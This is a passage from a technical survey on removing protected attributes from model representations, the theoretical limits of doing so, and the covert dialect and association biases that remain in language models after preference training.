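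where Z contains n vectors of d numbers each. Similar vectors need few bits. If people of the same gender have similar vectors, storing each gender separately takes fewer bits than storing everyone together. With d/ε² = 1, the four points take 1 bit each when stored together and 0.79 bits each when stored by group, so the rate does detect their pattern.

FaRM trains a network to transform the vectors so that the rate within each group is as high as possible, which makes vectors in the same group less alike. It also maximises the overall rate to preserve other information. Another version uses task labels and minimises the overall rate instead, so that the groups overlap. The task loss keeps all the vectors from becoming the same.

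Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, kept the overall rate close to its original value b. Their method, KRaM, maximises

R(Z | K) − λ · |R(Z) − b|

Here K contains the similarities between people's attribute labels, and R(Z | K) is a version of the rate that gives more weight to pairs with similar labels. If the overall rate could change freely, the groups might spread out without overlapping as it grew, or all the vectors might collapse to nearly the same point as it shrank. Because KRaM needs only similarities between labels, it can also erase a continuous attribute, such as age in years, without dividing people into bands.

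On BERT vectors for the biographies, FaRM reduced an attacker's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.6% to 55.6%, close to the 53.9% achieved by always guessing the more common gender. But accuracy at predicting profession also fell, from 80.9% to 55.8%.

The rate can also miss differences between groups, because it depends only on the average squares and products of the numbers in the vectors. Suppose group A consists of four points on a circle, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and group B of four more, at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. The rate is the same for group A, group B and both together, and no other arrangement on the circle would have a higher rate. Neither method could therefore improve its objective by moving the points, yet a nonlinear classifier can tell the groups apart perfectly.

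### LEOPARD: matching whole distributions

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) compare the full distributions of the groups with a method called LEOPARD. It minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, which is proportional to HSIC when there are two groups of equal size. LEOPARD erases with a projection, as the linear methods do, but chooses that projection using a nonlinear measure. For the points on the circle, it could project everything onto a line at 22.5°. Both groups would then land on the same four positions, ±0.92 and ±0.38, and no classifier could separate them.

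Saillenfest and Lemberger object that FaRM and KRaM learn functions that are invertible in principle, whereas a projection cannot be reversed. With LEOPARD, the user chooses how many dimensions the projection keeps. In practice, its measure did not remove strong linear differences well enough, so the better version applies a form of LEACE first. The table shows its results on the biographies, along with Saillenfest and Lemberger's own runs of the two older methods. Guessing gives 53.5% accuracy for gender.

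| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited BERT (768 dimensions) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |

LEOPARD did worse on the tweets. With only 15 dimensions left, the attacker still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM both lowered the attacker's accuracy on race to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. A projection can only delete whole directions, even when the attribute depends on a combination of directions that are each useful for something else.

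### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, removes the attribute gradually. Each round starts from the current vectors Xᵢ and has two steps:

1. Train a small network, the encoder, to turn Xᵢ into new vectors Z that depend less on the attribute S. Its loss is HSIC(Z, S) − a · HSIC(Z, X) − b · HSIC(Z, Xᵢ) − c · HSIC(Z, Y), where X is the original vector, Y is the task label, and a, b and c are weights. The subtracted terms reward the encoder for keeping other information.
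2. Find functions of Z that vary as closely as possible with X, Xᵢ and Y but have zero covariance with the attribute in the kernel's feature space. This is an eigenvalue problem, which standard software can solve directly. The values of these functions become the vectors for the next round.

The second step makes useful information more prominent, so the next encoder is less likely to discard it. On the biographies, an encoder trained in a single step, without these rounds, never reached full erasure. The supervised version of Obliviator uses the task labels, and the unsupervised version leaves out the terms with Y.

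The first comparison used BERT after fine-tuning on each task. After the best earlier method was applied, race could still be predicted with accuracy 12 points above chance on the mention task and 13 points above chance on the sentiment task, and gender 14 points above chance on the biographies. With the original BERT and no task labels, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points. Obliviator reduced accuracy to about chance in all six cases. Neither comparison included LEOPARD.

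Removing the last few percentage points of accuracy took most of the time. With the original BERT and no profession labels, lowering the attacker's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds, while lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds.

The loss of task accuracy depended on the model that produced the vectors. On the biographies, it was about the same for GPT-2 as for BERT and smaller for Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B. With DeepSeek and the supervised version, erasing gender completely reduced profession accuracy only slightly. Akbari and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the loss reflects how a particular model mixes gender with profession, not necessarily a link in the real world. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the DeepSeek vectors contain 4,096 numbers each, compared with 768 for BERT, and they average over all the words, while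 the BERT vectors come from a single position.

Erasure reduced sentiment accuracy more when race and sentiment were correlated. The researchers varied the share of happy tweets written in African-American English, with the opposite share among unhappy tweets, and ran the unsupervised version. The table gives sentiment accuracy at different stages of the erasure.

| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Before erasure | Race accuracy at 65% | Race accuracy at 55% |
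|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute this to skewed samples giving a biased estimate of HSIC. But the skew also makes sentiment a proxy for race. In the last row, the race label can be guessed with 80% accuracy just from whether a tweet is happy, so an eraser that hides race in that sample must also hide much of the sentiment.

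### Rebuilding the input without the attribute

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026), Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham use HSIC only to remove the attribute. A low HSIC shows that little dependence remains, but because the value depends on the kernel and the scale, a high HSIC doesn't show how much information there is. To preserve the other information, they train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an input and then rebuild it.

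The encoder e turns a vector x into a code of 512 numbers. The decoder d receives this code and the attribute c, such as the person's gender, and tries to rebuild x. The loss is

average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c)

Since the decoder is given the gender, the code can leave it out without making the reconstruction worse. If the encoder drops anything else, the reconstruction error rises. Training uses no task labels, and afterwards the code serves as the erased vector.

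The next table compares the methods on the biographies when an attacker can predict gender about equally well from each method's output. Always guessing the more common gender is correct 53.7% of the time.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, two Obliviator versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56% and 61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | about 56% to 65% |
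| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 76% | about 50% to 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 63% | 81% | about 66% to 74% |

The autoencoder kept more information about profession in every case, although the Llama figures come from a point where erasure was clearly incomplete. On the tweets, it did about as well as supervised Obliviator on the mention task, and better on sentiment when little race information was left. For each method, the researchers report the best-balanced of five training runs, so a typical run would look somewhat worse.

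The decoder can also change an attribute instead of removing it. When it was given the codes for women's biographies and the label "man", an existing gender classifier labelled 99.9% of the resulting vectors as men's. An existing profession classifier still reached 78.2% accuracy on these vectors.

### What the theorem guarantees

The paper's main theorem describes an ideal version of this method. It assumes that the attribute C and some remaining content U together determine the vector X, that different combinations always produce different vectors, and that U is independent of C. If the decoder then rebuilds X perfectly from the code Z and the attribute, and Z is independent of C, then

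I(X; Z) = H(X | C) = H(U)

H(X | C) is the most information about the vector X that any code Z computed from X can contain while staying independent of the attribute C. For any such code, I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C). The last term is the uncertainty left about X once Z and C are known. It is never negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed H(X | C), and it is 0 when X can be reconstructed perfectly from Z and C.

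The theorem does not show that training reaches this ideal, and the independence assumption rarely holds exactly. In the biographies, profession is content we want to keep, and it correlates with gender. The simplified example from the section on projection shows what can go wrong. Half of the people are women, 90% of the women are nurses and 90% of the men are surgeons. Suppose the code records only whether a person's profession is typical for their gender. 90% of women and 90% of men have a typical profession, so the code is independent of gender. A decoder given the code and the gender can work out the profession, so reconstruction is perfect.

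Yet this code doesn't help predict profession unless the gender is known, because half of the people with typical professions are nurses and half are surgeons. The theorem still applies, but the content U that it protects is typicality, not profession. The 74% accuracy on BERT shows that the trained encoder kept much more information about profession than this code does on the real biographies, where most professions are less extreme, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that result.

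The researchers also tested the method on artificial data in which one of three hidden numbers was related to the attribute. As they strengthened that relation, a neural attacker's accuracy on the attribute stayed at chance. The code kept nearly all the information about the two unrelated numbers and gradually lost information about the third.

### What a failed attacker can prove

The tests of FaRM and LEOPARD used small neural networks from scikit-learn, a standard software library, as attackers. Akbari and colleagues used ten attackers for each set of vectors and reported the highest accuracy. Three were neural networks with different starting weights, and seven were support vector machines, which classify a vector by its kernel similarity to selected training examples.

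Whether erasure appears to have worked can depend on the choice of attacker. In one experiment with a single-step encoder, neural networks scored at chance while a support vector machine reached about 80%. After the researchers compressed the same vectors with the second step of Obliviator, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The information had been in the vectors before compression, but in a form that was hard for the networks to learn.

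As a further check, they trained a network with five hidden layers on Obliviator's output and measured its accuracy on its own training data. A flexible network can usually memorise its training examples, but this one's accuracy fell to near chance. This is better evidence that the groups overlap than failure on new examples alone would be.

The main attacker for the autoencoder was also a network with five hidden layers, but the researchers tried other kinds too. On the mention task, where guessing gives 50.1% accuracy, a network with four hidden layers predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, but a support vector machine reached 56.0%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, reached 57.3%.

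They also tested for dependence without training a classifier, by computing HSIC between the codes and the race labels of new tweets, then shuffling the labels 500 times to see how large it would be by chance. With 1,000 tweets, none of 20 such tests on the mention data found a significant dependence. With 5,000 tweets, 13 of the 20 did, compared with about one expected by chance. On the sentiment data, 10 of 20 did. The codes therefore still contained some information about race, though much less than the original BERT vectors, for which all 20 tests found a dependence with only 1,000 tweets. Even when such a test finds no dependence, some information may remain.

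An attacker may also know how the eraser works and be able to reverse its edit. The paper gives the example of MiMiC, which changes vectors so that the averages and covariances of two groups match. The vectors came from a language model reading toxic and harmless prompts. New probes predicted toxicity from the edited vectors with 71.3% accuracy, but reversing the edit raised this to 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unedited vectors. Accuracy was 77.1% on the autoencoder's output, and that edit can't be reversed exactly because the autoencoder's code is smaller than its input. An auditor who tested only the edited vectors would have thought that MiMiC hid toxicity better than the autoencoder did.

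### The model stays the same

None of these erasers change the model's weights, so the model still produces the original vectors for every new text, and a probe can predict gender from those vectors with about 99% accuracy. Erasure can therefore hide gender only from people who receive the edited vectors and cannot run the model on the text themselves.

Putting an eraser inside a model that writes text is harder, because small errors build up from word to word. Replacing the final vectors of Qwen2.5-7B with ones the autoencoder rebuilt from a 512-number code raised perplexity from 3.44 to 2,807 and made the text unusable. Rebuilding the vectors without changing the attribute did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error. The researchers got fluent text by keeping the model's own vector and adding only the difference between the decoder's outputs for the two attribute values. This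 steers what the model writes, but the result still includes the original vector and any information it carries about the attribute.

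## What cannot be erased without loss

The erasers in the previous section usually reduced accuracy on the main task. Better methods have made that loss smaller, but some losses are unavoidable. Several theorems describe these losses, each for a different goal and under its own assumptions.

### The base-rate bound

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose correct label is positive. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a classifier with two labels satisfies demographic parity, its error rates on two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

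error(men) + error(women) ≥ |base rate(men) − base rate(women)|

The proof makes no assumptions about the classifier, its training or the sizes of the groups. It also applies to complete erasure, which guarantees demographic parity.

In the invented table of doctors in the first section, 60% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons. Suppose a model labels 40% of each group "surgeon". Out of 100 men, it misses at least 20 of the 60 surgeons. Out of 100 women, it labels at least 20 who are not surgeons. The error rate is at least 20% for each group, so the two rates add up to at least 40%. If the model labels 60% of each group instead, it can be right about every man, but it must be wrong about at least 40% of the women.

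The general proof follows the same reasoning. If the model labels a share r of each group positive, a group's error rate is at least the distance between r and that group's base rate, since each error changes the number of positive labels by one. The distance from 60% to r plus the distance from r to 20% is at least the distance from 60% to 20%.

Overall accuracy can hide this loss. If women were only 5% of the doctors, a model that labelled 60% of each group could be right about 98% of all doctors while being wrong about 40% of the women.

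Partial erasure lowers the minimum. Zhao and Gordon proved that it falls by the remaining difference between the groups' rates of positive labels. They also proved a version for representations, in which it falls by the total variation distance between the groups' vectors. For two equally large groups, that distance is twice the leakage to the best possible attacker. If this attacker identified gender with 60% accuracy, which is 0.10 above chance, the distance would be 0.20, and the error rates in the example would have to add up to at least 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.

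The bound does not apply to equalized odds, because the proof requires r to be the same for both groups. A perfect classifier labels 60% of the men and 20% of the women "surgeon". Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds with no errors. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes a similar point about accuracy parity, which requires only that the groups have equal error rates. A difference in base rates therefore does not by itself force a loss of accuracy under equalized odds, though the constraint can still make an imperfect classifier less accurate, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on census data.

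### How much perfect erasure can keep

The base-rate bound concerns accuracy on one task. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, asked how much information about the whole original vector can survive if none about the attribute does. With X for the original vector, A for the attribute and Z for the erased vector, the limit is the one that the autoencoder method in the previous section reaches in the ideal case:

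I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

H(X | A) is the uncertainty that remains about the vector X once the group A is known. The eraser computes Z from X alone, and Z contains no information about A, so I(Z; X), the information Z keeps about X, equals I(Z; X | A), which cannot exceed H(X | A).

The researchers assume that the number of possible vectors is finite and larger than the number of groups, and that no vector occurs in two groups. A vector then determines its group, so H(X | A) equals H(X) − H(A). If the data contains equally many men and women, erasing gender need remove only one bit. For example, if each gender had 1,024 equally likely vectors, the original vector would contain 11 bits and the erased one could keep 10.

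To reach this limit, an eraser can pair each woman's vector with a man's and give both the same output. When all vectors are equally likely, every pairing keeps the same number of bits, but some are much more useful. Pairing female nurses with male nurses preserves the profession, while pairing them with male surgeons makes it impossible to recover from the output. If 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses, no pairing can match everyone by profession. By the base-rate bound, the error rates for women and men must add up to at least 0.80, so with equally many of each, profession accuracy cannot exceed 60%. The theorem behind the autoencoder method avoids this conflict only by assuming that the content to be kept is independent of the attribute.

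One-to-one pairing also requires the groups to have the same number of vectors, with the same set of probabilities. When they don't, the paper's erasure function gives all groups the same distribution of outputs by assigning vectors to outputs partly at random, with as little randomness as possible. This still erases perfectly, but the researchers state that it cannot reach the limit.

That is true of an eraser without randomness, but a random one can reach the limit if it is allowed more outputs. Suppose there are two possible vectors for women, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and two for men, with probabilities of 50% each. The table shows how a random eraser could divide these probabilities among three outputs.

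| Original vector | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, first vector (70%) | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Women, second vector (30%) | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Men, first vector (50%) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Men, second vector (50%) | 0% | 30% | 20% |

The three outputs occur 50%, 30% and 20% of the time for both women and men, so the output gives no information about gender. But someone who already knows the gender can work out the original vector from the output, which is required to reach the limit.

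In experiments on artificial three-dimensional vectors, the researchers' function erased the attribute completely. It kept as much of the other information as theoretically possible when the groups' probabilities matched, and less than that when they did not. INLP and LEACE kept a lot of information but leaked the attribute, while FaRM and KRaM hid the attribute but lost much of the other information.

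The advantage was smaller on real data, when the researchers erased gender from GloVe vectors and religion from OpenAI's vectors for online comments. Their function leaked less of the erased information than the other methods but preserved only about as much of the rest as FaRM and KRaM. A toxicity classifier trained on the erased comment vectors gave more similar scores across religions, with a small increase in error. The function depends on how likely each vector is in each group, which the researchers had to estimate from a limited sample of vectors with up to 3,072 numbers each.

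### Revealing the task and nothing else

A stricter goal is a representation that reveals the answer to one task and nothing else. For example, a phone could send such a representation to a face-verification service instead of a photograph. Researchers had informally proposed this goal as least-privilege learning, named after the computer security rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) formally defined the goal and proved that no useful representation can meet it when the correct label is uncertain.

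Stadler and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the task label, since anyone who uses the service has to reveal it. The label alone can reveal other attributes. In a collection of faces labelled with many attributes, "attractive" had a correlation of −0.31 with "male", so a service that learned only whether someone was labelled attractive would also learn something about their gender. Stadler and colleagues call this fundamental leakage, and ask how much a representation adds to it.

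The attacker's ratio for an attribute is the accuracy of an attacker who predicts it from the representation and the label, divided by the accuracy of one who has only the label. The usefulness ratio is task accuracy with the representation, divided by the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The theorem is that the attacker's ratio is at least as large as the usefulness ratio for at least one attribute. If a representation raises accuracy on a balanced task from 50% to 80%, its usefulness ratio is 1.6, so there is some attribute that an attacker can predict at least 1.6 times as accurately with the representation as without it.

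The main assumption is that every input could have any label, as when people might disagree about whether a face is smiling. The proof uses a formula for the largest ratio that any attribute can reach if the attacker does not know the label:

sum over all outputs z of: max over inputs x of P(z | x)

Knowing the label would normally rule out some inputs and could lower this sum. Under the assumption, it rules out none, so the largest ratio stays the same. Since the task label is a property of the input, the sum also limits how useful the representation can be.

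The attribute in the proof is artificial, close to a serial number for the input. Suppose a service receives one of two outputs for each of 1,000 equally likely photographs, and each output corresponds to half of them. Leaving the label aside, seeing the output doubles the chance of guessing the photograph, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, yet the output might reveal nothing about race or gender. The theorem therefore rules out hiding everything except the task, but not hiding one attribute chosen in advance.

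The assumption can also be avoided if the label is a fixed function of the input. A phone can then send just the label, which reveals nothing beyond itself. A user could have least privilege, for example, by agreeing to disclose the model's own answer instead of a label that people might dispute. But the service would receive only that answer, not a vector it could use for other tasks.

In experiments, the exposed attributes were ordinary ones. Stadler and colleagues trained networks to predict each of 12 attributes in a set of 13,143 faces. For every task, an attacker using the network's vectors gained more in predicting at least one other attribute than the network gained on its task. For example, the vectors of a network trained to recognise smiling helped to predict whether the person was white. When the researchers used gradient reversal to hide the most exposed attribute, it became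 harder to predict, but the attacker's gain on some other attribute still exceeded the gain on the task, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect.

### Fairness on every later task

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee fair decisions by everyone who later uses it. Some researchers had hoped that an organisation could publish one representation with this guarantee.

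A classifier that satisfies demographic parity can stop doing so when the population changes. Unless it gives everyone the same answer, there must be someone in one group whom it accepts and someone in the other whom it rejects. If half the population were like the first person and half like the second, it would accept everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

Less extreme changes also matter. Suppose a representation contains only seniority, and men and women are equally senior in the original data. If a job advertisement mostly reaches senior men and junior women, seniority will reveal gender among the applicants. Earlier papers with positive results do not contradict this, because their methods used data from the population on which they measured fairness.

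Even when the population is fixed, a representation that allows perfect accuracy on two tasks can be used in a way that violates equalized odds. Suppose one task is to identify surgeons, again 60% of the men and 20% of the women, and the other is to identify Spanish speakers, who are half of each gender in every profession. The representation must reveal both who is a surgeon and who speaks Spanish. Someone could then label the surgeons as the Spanish speakers, which would give a true positive rate of 60% for men and 20% for women.

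Lechner and colleagues proved that this happens with any two different tasks unless the groups have equal base rates on both. If every classifier must satisfy equalized odds, the perfect classifier for each task must also satisfy it when used for the other task. Each person has one of four combinations of labels, and these conditions force each combination to be equally common in both groups, which makes the base rates equal. Lechner and colleagues overlooked the case where the labels of the two tasks are exact opposites. In that case, a representation that contains only one of the two labels meets every condition, whatever the base rates.

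These results concern protection against every possible user, including malicious ones. In the example, a user who chose the most accurate classifier for each task would satisfy equalized odds. *Fair Representation* (2021) derives approximate guarantees for several fairness criteria at once on unknown tasks, and these become exact only when base rates are equal.

### When the labels are biased

The base-rate bound counts every disagreement with the recorded label as an error, even if the label is wrong. Suppose managers judged 60% of the men and 20% of the women suitable for promotion, when 40% of each group really were. Out of every hundred people in each group, they approved 20 unsuitable men and rejected 20 suitable women. A model that judged everyone correctly would satisfy demographic parity, yet it would appear wrong about 20% of each group. Its measured error rates for the two groups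 would add up to 0.40, the minimum the bound allows, although its true error would be zero.

Chouldechova and Roth give the example of predicting whether a prisoner will commit another crime after release. The data record who gets arrested, not who commits crimes, and police arrest more people where they patrol more heavily.

Researchers have formalised this reply in several ways. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that unknown correct labels exist and that a biased labeller, who tries to be accurate, produced the recorded ones. It reweights the training examples so that training on the recorded labels amounts to training on the correct ones. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) considers data with wrong labels or missing examples for a disadvantaged group. It proves that, under several models of such bias, requiring equal true positive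 rates across groups during training recovers the most accurate classifier for the true data.

In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019), Dutta, Wei and colleagues assumed instead that the labels are right but the features are noisier for the disadvantaged group. A classifier with equal true positive rates may then look less accurate than an unfair one. They proved that there are always ideal data distributions for which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. Because this is always true, it is no evidence that the data in a particular case are biased.

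A direct test needs both biased and better labels for the same people, which few datasets have. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used one with 856 students, which contains both people's guesses about how well each student would do at school and the actual results. The researchers trained models on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses, but fairness and accuracy tended to improve together when measured against the actual results. The dataset is small, and the actual results probably contain some bias too.

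The reply does not work for every label. In He and colleagues' chest X-rays, the base rates of a collapsed lung with and without a chest tube differ by 0.77, so completely hiding the tube would make the error rates on the two groups add up to at least 0.77. Unless there is evidence that the diagnoses are wrong, those errors would be real mistakes about patients. Chouldechova and Roth point out that a loss of measured accuracy is visible at once, while the gain depends on believing that a model should not reproduce the world as recorded in its data.

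When the labels are biased, this reply answers the base-rate bound, because corrected labels may have more similar base rates. It can also answer the two-task theorem by Lechner and colleagues if the corrected base rates are equal on both tasks. It does not affect the limit on perfect erasure or the result about changing populations, since neither involves labels. It also does not affect the least-privilege theorem as long as the corrected label remains uncertain.

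### Losses above the minimum

Another reply is that some of the loss seen in practice comes from how a particular model mixes the attribute with the task. For example, erasing gender reduced profession accuracy less on some stronger models. This can explain losses larger than the theorems require, but it does not answer any of the theorems, because they hold for every model.

Zhao and Gordon trained networks to predict income on the UCI Adult data, with an adversary that predicted gender. In their data, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women had high incomes, so the base rates differ by 0.197. Subtracting the gap in positive predictions from 0.197 gives the minimum in the last column.

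| Weight of the adversary's loss | Sum of the error rates | Gap in positive predictions | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

With a weight of up to 5 on the adversary's loss, the network came much closer to demographic parity with only a small increase in errors. Increasing the weight to 50 added 0.065 to the sum of the error rates, while the bound's minimum for that sum rose by only 0.004. The sum was well above the minimum at every weight, because income is hard to predict even without an adversary. The bound therefore did not force the extra errors. They may have come from the way the network mixed gender with income, or from weighting the adversary's loss so heavily that the network learned the income task less well.

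In the experiments on artificial vectors, some of the loss clearly came from the method. Starting from the same vectors, FaRM and KRaM lost much more information than the function by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues.

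## What fine-tuning and preference training leave behind

The theorems in the previous section concern hiding an attribute completely. Companies that build chat models usually aim only to stop the model from giving prejudiced answers, so they train it further but let it represent race and gender. This often works well on direct questions, but researchers have found that the same models can still give stereotyped answers when a prompt only hints at a group or asks for associations instead of opinions. They call this bias covert or implicit, and they call the bias that direct questions reveal overt or explicit.

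### How further training changes a model

A pretrained model continues any text it receives, whether or not the result is useful. Fine-tuning continues its training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the classic version, a separate network learns to predict these choices as a score, called the reward, and the language model learns to give answers with a high reward. To keep the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

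average reward − β · KL(new model, old model)

where KL again measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For any two answers y and z to the same prompt, the best solution satisfies

P_new(y) / P_new(z) = P_old(y) / P_old(z) × exp((reward(y) − reward(z)) / β)

Suppose the old model was equally likely to agree or disagree with a racist statement, and disagreeing gets 3β more reward. The odds of agreeing fall from 1 to e⁻³ ≈ 0.05, so the probability falls from 50% to about 5%. Now suppose the old model was three times as likely to complete a description of a dialect speaker with "lazy" as with "clever". If both words get the same reward, perhaps because no rater saw such a prompt, the ratio stays at three to one.

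Real training only approximates this solution, and because all prompts share the same weights, a change for one prompt can affect others. A small invented model shows how large this effect might be. Its log-odds of giving a stereotyped answer are u · a + w · q, where a is 1 if the stereotype is relevant and 0 otherwise, and q is 3 if the prompt asks outright whether the stereotype is true and 0 otherwise. Before fine-tuning, u is 1 and w is 0, so when the stereotype is relevant, the model gives the stereotyped answer 73% of the time, whether or not the prompt asks about it outright.

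Suppose a language model's log-odds of giving a stereotyped answer are u + wq. Here u is the strength of a learned association, and q is a feature that equals 3 when the prompt asks about the stereotype directly and 0 when it doesn't. At first u = 1 and w = 0, so the model gives the stereotyped answer 73% of the time on both kinds of prompt. Developers then fine-tune it on direct questions until it gives that answer only 5% of the time, which requires log-odds of −3. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its feature, so w moves three times as far as u, and training ends with u = 0.6 and w = −1.2. On indirect prompts, the model still gives the stereotyped answer 65% of the time. Most of the improvement on direct questions came from the change in w, which lowers the log-odds only when the question is direct.

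### Judging people by their dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared what models associate with African Americans when a prompt mentions them explicitly and when it contains only their dialect. They used 2,019 tweets in African-American English, each paired with a translation into standard English, such as "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real". They also used about 2,000 tweets in each dialect that were not matched for meaning. They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy" as the next word. They tested 12 models, from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4.

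The adjectives came from a series of psychology studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose the words that best described various ethnic groups. Crowd workers had rated how favourable each adjective is, from −2 to 2. The models' covert associations were less favourable than any those studies recorded in people. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two of the 12 models that had undergone preference training, the strongest covert associations were all negative and the strongest overt ones were all positive.

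The next table compares GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which had no preference training. It gives the average favourability of the five strongest adjectives.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Of the two changes, only the improvement in overt associations is statistically significant. Preference training widened the gap between overt and covert stereotypes from 1.37 to 2.08, which Hofmann and colleagues describe as making the discrepancy worse, but the gap grew only because the overt associations improved. The comparison used nine prompts, so it could have missed a modest change in the covert associations. Their explanation, which matches the formula above, is that common datasets for preference training contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

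Dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. In trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African-American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African-American English and 22.8% for standard English. They also matched speakers of African-American English to less prestigious occupations. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing cannot fully explain it. Larger models processed the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice.

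These decisions are artificial, since no court would ask a model to choose between two verdicts based on one tweet. But they show that the associations can influence a model's choice when it has little other information.

### Association tests for chat models

Caliskan and colleagues could measure associations in word vectors directly, but companies rarely publish the vectors inside their chat models. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, therefore turned the test into a prompt. It gives the model a list of words and asks it to write one of two group labels, such as "boy" or "girl", after each. The bias score is

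(share of the first label's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of the second label's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

A score of 1 means every word follows the stereotype, and 0 means no overall bias toward or against it. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned "boy" to five of seven science subjects and "girl" to five of seven arts and humanities subjects, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43.

The researchers ran more than 33,000 prompts on eight models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3, and four models based on Meta's Llama. The prompts covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and on average the models leaned towards 19 of them. Yet GPT-4 looked nearly unbiased on standard benchmarks. On BBQ questions where the context doesn't settle the answer, 98% of the time it correctly answered that there was not enough information.

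In a second test, the models had to make decisions. For example, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The models tended to follow the stereotypes, though less strongly than in the word tests. They refused about 20% of the decision requests but none of the word tests, so their safety training seems to have had no effect on how they handled the word tests.

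When one prompt contained both tests, a rise of 1 in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. A discriminatory decision that was 50% likely at a score of 0 would be 73% likely at a score of 1. This relationship may overstate how well the word test predicts decisions elsewhere, because the two tasks had matching content and GPT-4's word list was still in its context when it made the decision.

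Bias was weaker when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. It then approved favourable assignments about equally often for marginalised and other groups (average yes-to-no ratios of 0.97 and 0.93), but it approved unfavourable ones more often for marginalised groups (0.85 against 0.59). This may help explain why Abdullah X and Chen and Xiao found such small effects of names on applicants' scores, since their models scored each file separately. An employer who asks a model to choose between two applicants could see more bias than one who asks it to score each separately.

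Bai and colleagues did not test models that had only been pretrained, so their results cannot show whether further training reduced the associations, increased them or left them unchanged.

### When "black" could mean a colour

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, made that comparison with Llama 3 70B, for which Meta released versions from before and after fine-tuning and preference training. Their 9,232 prompts covered associations between "black" and negative traits, guilt and weapons. A direct prompt has the model say how far it agrees that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet", while an association prompt has it pair the same words.

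| Share of answers biased against "black" | Before further training | After further training | Unbiased value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Association prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

The training nearly eliminated one kind of bias and greatly increased the other. But "black" and "white" are also colours. When the researchers replaced them with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model scored 38.5% on the association prompts, below the unbiased value. When they specified that the words meant colours, it scored 93.6%, about the same as on the ambiguous prompts.

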